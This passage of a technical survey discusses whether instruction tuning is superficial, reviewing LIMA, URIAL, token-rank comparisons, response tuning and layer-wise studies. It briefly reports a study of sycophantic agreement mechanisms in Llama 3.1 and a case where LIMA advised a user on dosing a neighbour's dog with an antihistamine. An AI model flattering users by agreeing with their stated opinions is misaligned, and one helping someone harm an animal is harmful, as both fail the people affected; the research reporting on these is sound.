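If a model infers what a speaker means, its interpretation should depend on who is speaking. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models with two invented speakers whose instructions left out details. Pragmatic Pia expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, and GPT did so in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%. Literal Lisa often did not mean what the context suggested. Even after feedback indicated that the contextual interpretation was probably wrong for her, GPT chose it in 79% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 70%.

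Claude's rate was the same for both speakers, while the other two models changed their behavior somewhat. Claude's consistency is not clearly worse than what people do, since some people also kept the usual reading and only became less confident, while others began to vary their choices.

All three models had been post-trained, as had the eight in *PILAPS* (2026), a newer benchmark of pragmatic inference in English and Mandarin. Such tests measure what current assistants can do without isolating the effect of tuning. To measure that effect, researchers could give Pia's and Lisa's instructions to the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model and compare the probabilities of the two readings. If tuning improves inference about the speaker, the difference between the results for Pia and Lisa should grow from stage to stage, even when every version answers in the right format.

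## LIMA, URIAL and how little tuning is enough

In the AmbiBench experiment, 272 prompts were enough to teach GPT-3 to resolve one kind of ambiguous task. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued much more broadly that models need little tuning. Under its superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

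A subdistribution is a part of the full range of text a model can produce. In the mixture view, the hypothesis is that tuning changes P(d|x), the weights on types of document, but hardly changes P(y|x, d), the text within each type. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if tuning mostly selects a format, a rather small set of examples should be enough. But success with little data does not prove that only the format changed, because a few examples might also teach a new ability, particularly one the model almost had already.

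### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 requests with responses, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from Reddit and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and they wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but responses in a single style, that of a helpful assistant, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or written in the first person and changed "This article" at the start of wikiHow pages to "The following answer". Their own responses usually acknowledged the question before answering it.

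They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion parameters, on this set without RLHF. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts.

| Opponent | Share of prompts where LIMA was as good or better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| text-davinci-003 | 65% |

The table counts ties in LIMA's favor, so workers preferred GPT-4's response on 57% of prompts. These opponents also had different base models, so the comparison mixes the effects of pretraining and tuning. A fifth opponent is more informative because it was the same LLaMA model that LIMA started from, tuned on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset that imitates an OpenAI model. Workers tended to prefer LIMA.

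In further experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, increasing the data up to 16-fold did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of the responses. Filtering the Stack Exchange data for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions also produced better results than wikiHow's uniform "how to" titles.

LIMA had no conversations in its training data, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations to the data and repeated the tuning, failures fell from 15 in 42 responses to 1 in 46. They argue that 30 examples are too few to teach a model to hold a conversation, so the examples must have brought out an ability it already had.

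These results are based on how people and ChatGPT judged the responses, not on tests of knowledge or reasoning. The researchers who wrote the training prompts had been in significant contact with those who wrote most of the test prompts, which may have made the test easier for LIMA.

### Comparing two models word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their tuned versions at every token. They gave a query q to the tuned model, which wrote a response o by choosing its most probable token at each step. They then gave the base model the query and the first t − 1 tokens of that response, and found the rank of the tuned model's next token in the base model's list:

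$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ in } p_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})$$

A position is unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Suppose a user asks for the smallest breed of dog and the tuned model writes "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." The ranks below are invented, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

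| Part of the response | Rank in the base model's list | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Thank | 40 | Shifted |
| you for | 1, 1 | Unshifted |
| asking | 2 | Marginal |
| ! | 1 | Unshifted |
| The | 3 | Marginal |
| smallest breed is the Chihuahua . | 1 for all six | Unshifted |

The two models agree on nine of twelve tokens, or 75%, and eleven are among the base model's top three. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the real averages over 1,000 queries were 77.7% agreement and 92.2% in the top three, so the top choices differed at about 22% of positions. In three pairs of models, 5% to 8% of positions were shifted.

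The words that shifted most often concerned style or safety, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In an example about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. The models differed more at the start of a response than later.

This is good evidence that the base model knew about Chihuahuas, but it understates what tuning does. At every position, the base model received everything the tuned model had already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", the text is clearly a response, so the tuned model's text has already established the type of document. If the base model gives "Thank" a probability of 0.001, it will start this way only once in a thousand attempts, even though it ranks eleven of the twelve tokens in its top three. Without the tuned model's text, it may write another question about dogs.

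Comparing ranks also misses differences in probability. Two models can both rank a token first, one with a probability of 0.4 and the other with 0.99. This doesn't matter when software always takes the top token, but with random sampling the first model will often produce a different one. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of contrast in Mistral 7B. The base model's output quality depended heavily on the sampling settings, while the tuned version did about equally well under all of them.

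### Three examples in place of tuning

If tuning changes so few choices, a prompt might make the same changes. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every query. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then shows three queries with answers. The queries are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The last answer declines to help and suggests talking to someone. All three answers are friendly, and the headings "Query" and "Answer" mark where each part begins.

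GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated responses to 1,000 queries from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | Template without examples | URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL closed most of the gap for the smallest Llama model and slightly outscored tuning on the other two models. Almost a third of the small Llama model's gain came from the safety score, which rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with a prompt that demonstrates a refusal. The style of the examples also mattered. Worked examples with plain answers raised the average only to 3.18, which suggests that base models needed to be shown what kind of answer the judges liked as well as where an answer goes.

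Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning. They write that coding, mathematics and software agents may still require tuning.

Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Base model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
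| Mistral 7B (first version) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On the first turn, URIAL beat tuning only for Mistral and Llama 2 70B, two models that Lin and colleagues had also used. It scored well below tuning for the stronger models, and the gap was much larger on the second turn. Part of the second-turn gap arose because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

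Longer prompts did not close the gap either, because first-turn scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. With six examples, pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 7.81 to 2.13. But removing the questions from a three-example prompt made little difference, which resembles the result of tuning models on responses alone.

Official tuned models were trained on far more data than fits in a prompt, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples. For a later version of Mistral 7B, the two methods had almost identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and tuning scored higher with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompts, which had 20 to 30. This supports the hypothesis for small amounts of data, because prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged, did as well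 as tuning. However, tuning on single-turn examples improved second-turn scores, while adding more of them to the prompt lowered those scores.

### Style that judges mistake for ability

Most of the evidence so far comes from judges who rate whole responses. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* how misleading such ratings can be. They tuned LLaMA models on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. In one case, the model explained a machine learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

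The tuned model closely imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the tuned model 81%. A second ChatGPT response to the same prompt contained a list 83% of the time. But accuracy on benchmarks did not improve. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| LLaMA model | Before tuning | Tuned on general conversations | Tuned on similar factual questions |
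|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The fall from 17 to 10 may overstate the loss of knowledge, because the test requires an exact match and chatty answers can fail it. Tuning on 6,000 synthetic questions in the style of the test raised scores, probably by teaching the models to recall facts and state them briefly.

This study weakens the case that Zhou and colleagues made for LIMA, because a high preference rate does not show that a model matches a competitor's abilities. It does not count against the hypothesis itself. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of ability and that light tuning helps a model use knowledge it already has. They recommend improving base models over collecting more imitation data.

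### The dispute over more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) made a more direct challenge in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and others on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics (GSM8K) or questions that require combining two facts. GPT-4o then compared the responses, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

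| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Win rate, LIMA data | Win rate, task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-fact questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge strongly preferred the model that was usually wrong. Given the percentages, the judge must have chosen a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 16% of the problems. The task-trained model wrote its solutions as terse steps, and the judge evidently preferred a friendlier style.

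Raghavendra and colleagues also increased the amount of task data, up to 7,500 examples for mathematics. A power law fitted the results:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This growth must eventually stop because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the curves had not flattened after a thousand examples, although a simple version of the hypothesis suggests they would. Instruction following improved less predictably with more data than mathematics did.

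To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors. Format errors improved within the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning errors kept falling. This counts against the claim that tuning affects only format. But the models may have learned either to reason better or to apply reasoning they could already do, and the researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

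Their test of new knowledge has the same ambiguity. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, such as who is the father of Spotify's most-streamed artist of 2023. They then put a description of the event in the prompt.

| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 49 | 34 |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 58 | 48 |
| Tuned on older two-step questions | 86 | 71 |

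The base model missed half of the direct questions even though the answers were in its prompt, so it probably had the information but failed to respond properly. General tuning on LIMA's data accounted for 14 of the 37 points gained on two-step questions. The other 23 came from training on questions of the same form, which again could have either taught a new skill or improved access to an existing one.

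Training for long reasoning seems to affect word choice later into a response than ordinary instruction tuning does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, repeated the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek R1. Many of the differing words were again stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". But the rate of disagreement with a small instruction-tuned model fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to around 30% instead of staying low. The difference in size does not explain this, because a small reasoning model of the same family agreed closely with the large one throughout.

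### The shortest program that does the task

These disputes are hard to settle while "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no exact meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to replace them with a length in bits. A task T consists of a set of inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

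$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long if it couldn't use a model, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. With a good model, it might need only a short prompt. The hypothesis then becomes that many practical tasks that are complex on their own can be done by a short program that uses a pretrained model.

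In general, no procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program. The length of any working program is an upper limit, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs of three kinds. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and some contain a small set of additional parameters. They used the model itself to compress the text in a program. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1024 takes ten.

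They tested the open models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K mathematics problems, English-to-French translation and IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. Prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, training examples at medium lengths, and additional parameters when the program could be long.

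Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring performance to its limit. The definition answers the objection about more data by including a target score, so a short program can reach a good score even if a better score requires much more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes, 275 times the length of the one that reached 72.2%.

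It also answers a critique in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could use it after changes to just its output layer. By that standard, mathematical reasoning requires more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that changing only this layer produced programs that were neither short nor accurate compared with the alternatives, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to one part of the network.

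Their comparison of training stages is less favorable to the strong form of the hypothesis. Pretraining did make high scores possible, raising the best GSM8K result they could get from Olmo 3 7B from 1.1% with random parameters to 67.6%. But the pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, roughly the size of the whole model (three billion parameters at 16 bits each). After post-training, SmolLM3 scored 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10⁴ bits hardly improved the result. A shorter or better program for the pretrained model may exist, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, but one would also expect this result if post-training had taught the model something.

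The account also sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score, so people can accept every measurement and still disagree about the hypothesis. And it counts information but ignores computation. For example, a very short program could contain the rules of chess and an instruction to practice for a year, and the model would learn a great deal from the practice.

### What is superficial about reading a request

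Recognizing that a prompt is a request is superficial in almost any sense of the word. In the invented frog example from the first section, the base model put a weight of 0.05 on documents where a response follows the prompt. Picking out those documents takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits of information. The same information works for every request, so a fixed prompt such as URIAL can supply it.

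Choosing between readings of a request is different because the right choice varies with the request. No short program can list what every parent, customer and programmer means. It can only prompt the model to infer what the user wants, which works only if the model already has that ability. If a short program did raise a base model to human level on a good test of implied meaning, that would be strong evidence that the ability came from pretraining. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test this. Their tasks were mathematics problems, translation and IFEval's checkable instructions, all of which state outright what to do.

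As the AmbiBench result showed, light tuning can improve more than format. That tuning could be called "superficial" in the sense that it needed little data, but the model learned more than how a response should look.

Counting shifted tokens is also a poor way to detect a change in how a model interprets a prompt. For example, a base model and its tuned version might differ at only one word in a bedtime story about a frog, where the base model prefers that the arriving heron "ate" and the tuned model prefers "sang". That word decides whether the parent gets the story they wanted, but the comparison records only one shifted position in perhaps two hundred, or 0.5%.

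In one example, LIMA answered in the right format but may have misunderstood the request. A user complained about a neighbor's barking dog and asked what to slip into the dog's food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine and listed its side effects and available doses. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but Zhou and colleagues report that it did worse when the bad intent was implicit. In the dog example, LIMA may have missed what the user was planning, or it may have had too little training in when to refuse, since only 13 of its 1,000 training examples involved harmful requests.

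## Instruction following from training without instructions

LIMA's training set and URIAL's prompt both pair requests with replies, so either could teach a model how the two are connected. Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs such pairs. They trained some base models on replies without requests and others on a single narrow task, and in a third test they replaced training with a few handwritten rules. All three methods produced models that often followed instructions, though less well than models tuned in the ordinary way.

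The experiments used two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and an early 2024 version of OLMo. Each model tested was compared with a version of the same base model that had undergone ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data. A language model judged their responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Typical base model output scored in the low single digits, and models with reasonable responses scored above about 10%.

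The models always picked their most probable token, so no reply appeared through a lucky draw.

### Replies with the requests removed

Response tuning uses the same chat template as ordinary tuning but leaves the user's turn empty. For k replies y, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{empty instruction})$$

Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, training on responses alone fits only p(y), the overall distribution of responses. For example, a model might train on a story about a frog without seeing the request for it, so no training example shows that the story answers that request rather than a question about mortgages.

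| Model | Base, win rate | Response-tuned, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo 7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

According to a blog post by Hewitt and colleagues, Hewitt expected the model to write nonsense and ran the experiment only to confirm that the approach didn't work.

One possible explanation is that some replies restate the request. A LIMA reply about carbon offsets, for example, opens with "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects". GPT-4 identified 99 such replies among the 1,030 examples and rewrote them without the restatement. After training on the revised examples, response-tuned OLMo won 43.3% of comparisons, almost the same as before, although results varied more between training runs.

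A reply can also reveal the request without restating it. For example, a reader can guess from a tiramisu recipe that someone asked how to make tiramisu. But a model can infer this only if it has already learned how requests relate to recipes.

### Which reply a base model ranks higher

Response tuning could work if a base model already matches replies to requests but rarely produces any reply at all. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues drew two instruction-response pairs at random from the Alpaca data, (x, y) and (x′, y′), and checked whether

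$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

Both probabilities are for the same instruction, x. The table shows how often the inequality held. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo 7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Tuning did not improve the ranking. An idealized version of response tuning shows why that may not matter. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor g(y) that depends only on how much the output looks like a reply:

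$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, g(y)$$

The table uses invented numbers for the prompt "Write a story about a frog", with g set to 200 for replies and 1 for everything else.

| Output | Base model | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A story about a frog | 0.040 | 8.000 | 0.873 |
| An explanation of mortgages | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| Another writing prompt | 0.959 | 0.959 | 0.105 |

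The frog story goes from being rare to being the usual reply, while the ratio between the two replies stays at 40 to 1, which comes entirely from the base model.

A model could pass the ranking test by matching topics, because a reply to a random other instruction is usually about a different subject. The test would not show whether a base model assigns a higher probability to the sleeping-frog story than to the one in which a heron eats the frog. It may also underrate the models, since the probability of a whole text shrinks with its length and a short irrelevant reply can therefore score higher than a long relevant one. Comparing the probability of the same reply under two instructions, p(y|x) and p(y|x′), would remove the effect of length.

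Together, the two experiments suggest that models learn the basic link between request and reply in pretraining. Response tuning supplied no request-reply pairs, and the base models ranked replies as well as the tuned ones did. Training on pairs still helps, since ordinary tuning won about 57% of comparisons with response tuning.

### Poems, recipes and chess games

If a model only has to learn what good replies look like, training it on the wrong kind of reply should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base models on five narrow datasets and tested them on general requests. The table shows their win rates against models with ordinary instruction tuning.

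| Training task | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes from their names | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess produced a model that followed general instructions to some extent. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. The chess model responded to this and almost every other request with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest this is partly because chess games nearly always start with one of a few moves, so the model learned to put most of its probability on those openings.

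The mathematics model used the style of its training data mainly for requests that resembled that data. Hewitt and colleagues measured how closely each LIMA instruction resembled the GSM8K problems, then compared the model's responses with typical responses from both datasets. The model used GSM8K's style and notation when an instruction closely resembled the problems. Most of its other responses looked ordinary, except that they tended to end with four hash signs and a number, which is how GSM8K marks final answers.

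In the mixture view, narrow tuning seems to have raised the weight on all documents in which a reply follows a request, not only those in which a poem follows a title. But four of the five datasets do contain requests. Each example in the poetry data, for instance, consists of "Write a poem called" plus a title, followed by the poem. The models tuned on these four datasets were therefore trained on hundreds of fulfilled requests and had to extend the pattern to other subjects. This generalization is still striking, but it is weaker evidence than response tuning that a model can learn to follow instructions without instruction-response pairs.

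Users can get a model tuned for one task to act as a general chatbot, even if the company that tuned it assumes it will do only that task. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend giving such models the same safety tests as a chatbot.

### Three rules that replace training

The change that makes a model follow instructions may be simple, since so many kinds of training can produce it. The high agreement Lin and colleagues measured between base and tuned models does not prove this. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet the other 5% could be very hard to find and correct.

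To show that a simple change is enough, Hewitt and colleagues wrote a second language model by hand, in a short Python program. It gives each token w a score r(w, x), where x is the text so far, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v} e^{r(v,x)}}$$

At each step, the software multiplies these probabilities by the base model's and rescales the products so that they sum to 1:

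$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(v \mid x)$$

A token is likely to be chosen only if both models give it a reasonable probability. A score of s multiplies a token's probability by eˢ relative to a token with a score of zero. Three rules determine the scores.

| Rule | Tokens | Score | Relative effect |
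|---|---|---|---|
| End the response | The end-of-sequence token | 15t/250 after t tokens | 20 times as likely at 50 tokens, 400 times at 100 |
| Change 15 fixed tokens | Left angle bracket, vertical bar | −4 | 1/55 as likely |
| | "I" | −5 | 1/148 |
| | "We" | −3 | 1/20 |
| | "What" | −3 (−5 in the printed code) | 1/20 (1/148) |
| | "should" | −6 | 1/403 |
| | List and heading marks, line breaks, "!" | +1 | 2.7 times as likely |
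| Avoid repetition | Any token already used | −1.5 | 1/4.5 |

Each rule corrects a habit of the base model. Base models tend to run on too long, to repeat the template's markers, which contain angle brackets and vertical bars, or to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". During development, Hewitt noticed that they often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept writing variations on it, so he added the penalty for repetition.

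This invented example uses a vocabulary of four tokens. The prompt is a request for a story about a frog, and the model is about to write its first token.

| Token | Base model | Score | Rules model | Product | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left angle bracket | 0.50 | −4 | 0.009 | 0.0045 | 0.04 |
| "I" | 0.30 | −5 | 0.003 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| "Once" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.0741 | 0.71 |
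| "A" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.0247 | 0.24 |

The products sum to about 0.104, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The base model alone would have repeated a marker, but the combined model starts a story. "Once" remains three times as likely as "A" because the rules treat them alike. For a recipe request, the same rules would also leave the base model's preferences among recipe openings unchanged.

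With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, about the same as after the best narrow tuning. Removing the rule for ending the response lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing the repetition penalty lowered it to 14.3%, and removing the fixed changes lowered it to 16.3%.

The rules do not depend on what the user wants, with one small exception. The repetition penalty in the printed code seems to cover the words of the instruction as well as those of the response. This would make the model less likely to copy the request, but would not determine what it writes instead.

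Hewitt and colleagues do not claim that training teaches a model these rules, and they think narrow tuning probably doesn't teach them. The adapter shows only that a simple change is enough to make a base model follow many instructions. People also chose the rules and their scores by testing them on 56 practice requests, so both reflect some human judgment about what makes a good response.

### How much the win rates prove

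A model could reach a win rate of about 24.4% by following half of its instructions and winning half of those comparisons, or by following every instruction and winning a quarter of the comparisons, so the win rate does not measure how often a model followed instructions. The rate is also far below 50%, even though the opponent was itself a small, lightly tuned model. The three methods produce part of the effect of ordinary tuning, and response tuning produces much more of it than the other two.

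The base models' low scores make the improvement look larger than it is. The experiments put requests in a chat template that the base models had not been trained on, and the adapter raises scores partly by stopping the model from repeating that template. A prompt such as URIAL would have been a stronger baseline.

The judge was a language model, and earlier comparisons in mathematics showed that such judges can prefer a friendly wrong answer to a terse correct one. The narrowly tuned models did produce false claims. One answered that Kentucky was named after an explorer called Colonel James Kent, which is false but does respond to the question. Under the adapter, Llama 2 answered the same question about state names with general facts about the United States, such as size and population, so its response was on topic but didn't answer the question. Of the three adapter responses printed in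 the paper, Hewitt and colleagues consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

Another complication is that developers increasingly include instructions with responses in pretraining data. Meta has not ruled this out for Llama 2. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include such data in the version tested here, and its results for response tuning and narrow tuning were similar to Llama 2's. However, the paper reports adapter results only for Llama 2. If a base model had already trained on instruction data, it would still have learned the link between request and reply before tuning, but the result would be weaker evidence of what ordinary web text can teach.

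### Changes inside a tuned model

Comparing outputs cannot show how tuning changes a model's internal workings. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared the base model LLaMA with Vicuna, an instruction-tuned version of it. They measured how much each prompt token xₙ mattered to each response token yₘ by estimating how far the probability of yₘ would fall without xₙ:

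$$I_{n,m} = p(y_m \mid Z_m) - p(y_m \mid Z_m \text{ without } x_n)$$

Zₘ is the prompt plus the response so far. The density score is calculated by rescaling these values, dropping the small ones and combining the rest. It is high when a prompt token influences many parts of the response. Before a final normalization, a token with equal influence on 16 response tokens scores 8, and a token that influences only one scores 1. The table shows the average scores for the instruction words in three sets of prompts. People marked which of Vicuna's responses followed the instruction, whether or not the facts were right.

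| Prompts | Vicuna, followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all | LLaMA, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Instruction words had a more lasting influence on Vicuna's responses than on LLaMA's. Their influence also lasted longer in responses that followed the instruction than in those that didn't. In one example, when asked for the tone of an email, both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyze its tone.

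The direction of cause is uncertain. Wu and colleagues calculated each model's scores on its own responses, and a response that copies an email depends more on the email than on the instruction. The gap between Vicuna's two kinds of response is larger than the gap between the models, so LLaMA's average may be lower just because fewer of its responses were successful. Scoring both models on identical responses would distinguish these possibilities.

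Wu and colleagues also examined the parameters directly. For each attention head, they listed the pairs of words that it links most strongly. They then took 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and looked at the heads whose number of pairs containing a given verb had changed after tuning. In the first eight layers, 66% of those heads had gained pairs, compared with 50% for ordinary verbs. Mistral showed a similar difference, 69% to 53%. Neither model showed a significant difference in later layers. This may be partly because the method describes heads in terms of input words, which fits early layers better than later ones, where the model has already transformed the input.

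The changes in the feed-forward networks were small. ChatGPT labeled the main directions in each network by the kind of task they might serve. The share labeled for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5% and the share for coding from 28.6% to 29.5%, while the share for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The shares related to word structure, grammar and meaning hardly changed.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, looked at which layers of a model change during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They compared base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures equals 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same pattern. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The average internal state also moved much further in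 the final five layers than in any earlier layer.

Large changes near the output would be consistent with a model that processes a request much as before but selects words differently, as Llama 2 does with the adapter. They would not prove this, because a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues tested cause more directly by swapping blocks of layers between base and tuned models. Putting the tuned model's middle layers into the 13-billion-parameter base model raised MMLU accuracy by 0.003, while swapping the first or last fifth of the layers lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002. These differences amount to one to three questions in a thousand, and MMLU tests knowledge more than instruction following.

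Training only some of the layers had larger effects. On GSM8K, tuning the second of five blocks in OLMo 2 7B gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for tuning all layers by the same method. In the 1-billion-parameter model, tuning only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that effective alignment is concentrated in the middle layers. The evidence supports a narrower claim about which layers to train for school mathematics, since a model can treat a problem as a task to solve and still get it wrong.

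Two other studies from 2026 found that tuning strengthened or exposed something already in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads involved in agreeing with a user's stated opinion and found that the mechanism already existed in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The ten early heads that were strongest in the tuned version had more than twice the effect there that they had in the base version (0.116 compared with 0.051). This comparison exaggerates the increase because the heads were chosen for their strength after tuning. A line fitted to all the early heads had a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

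*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 models can keep track of things in a story. Tuning raised scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when the test asked an explicit question. On an implicit test of the same ability, tuning did not improve scores, and the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A researcher who used only the explicit questions could have concluded that tuning had taught the models to follow a story.

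## Base models of 2025 and 2026 that answer without tuning

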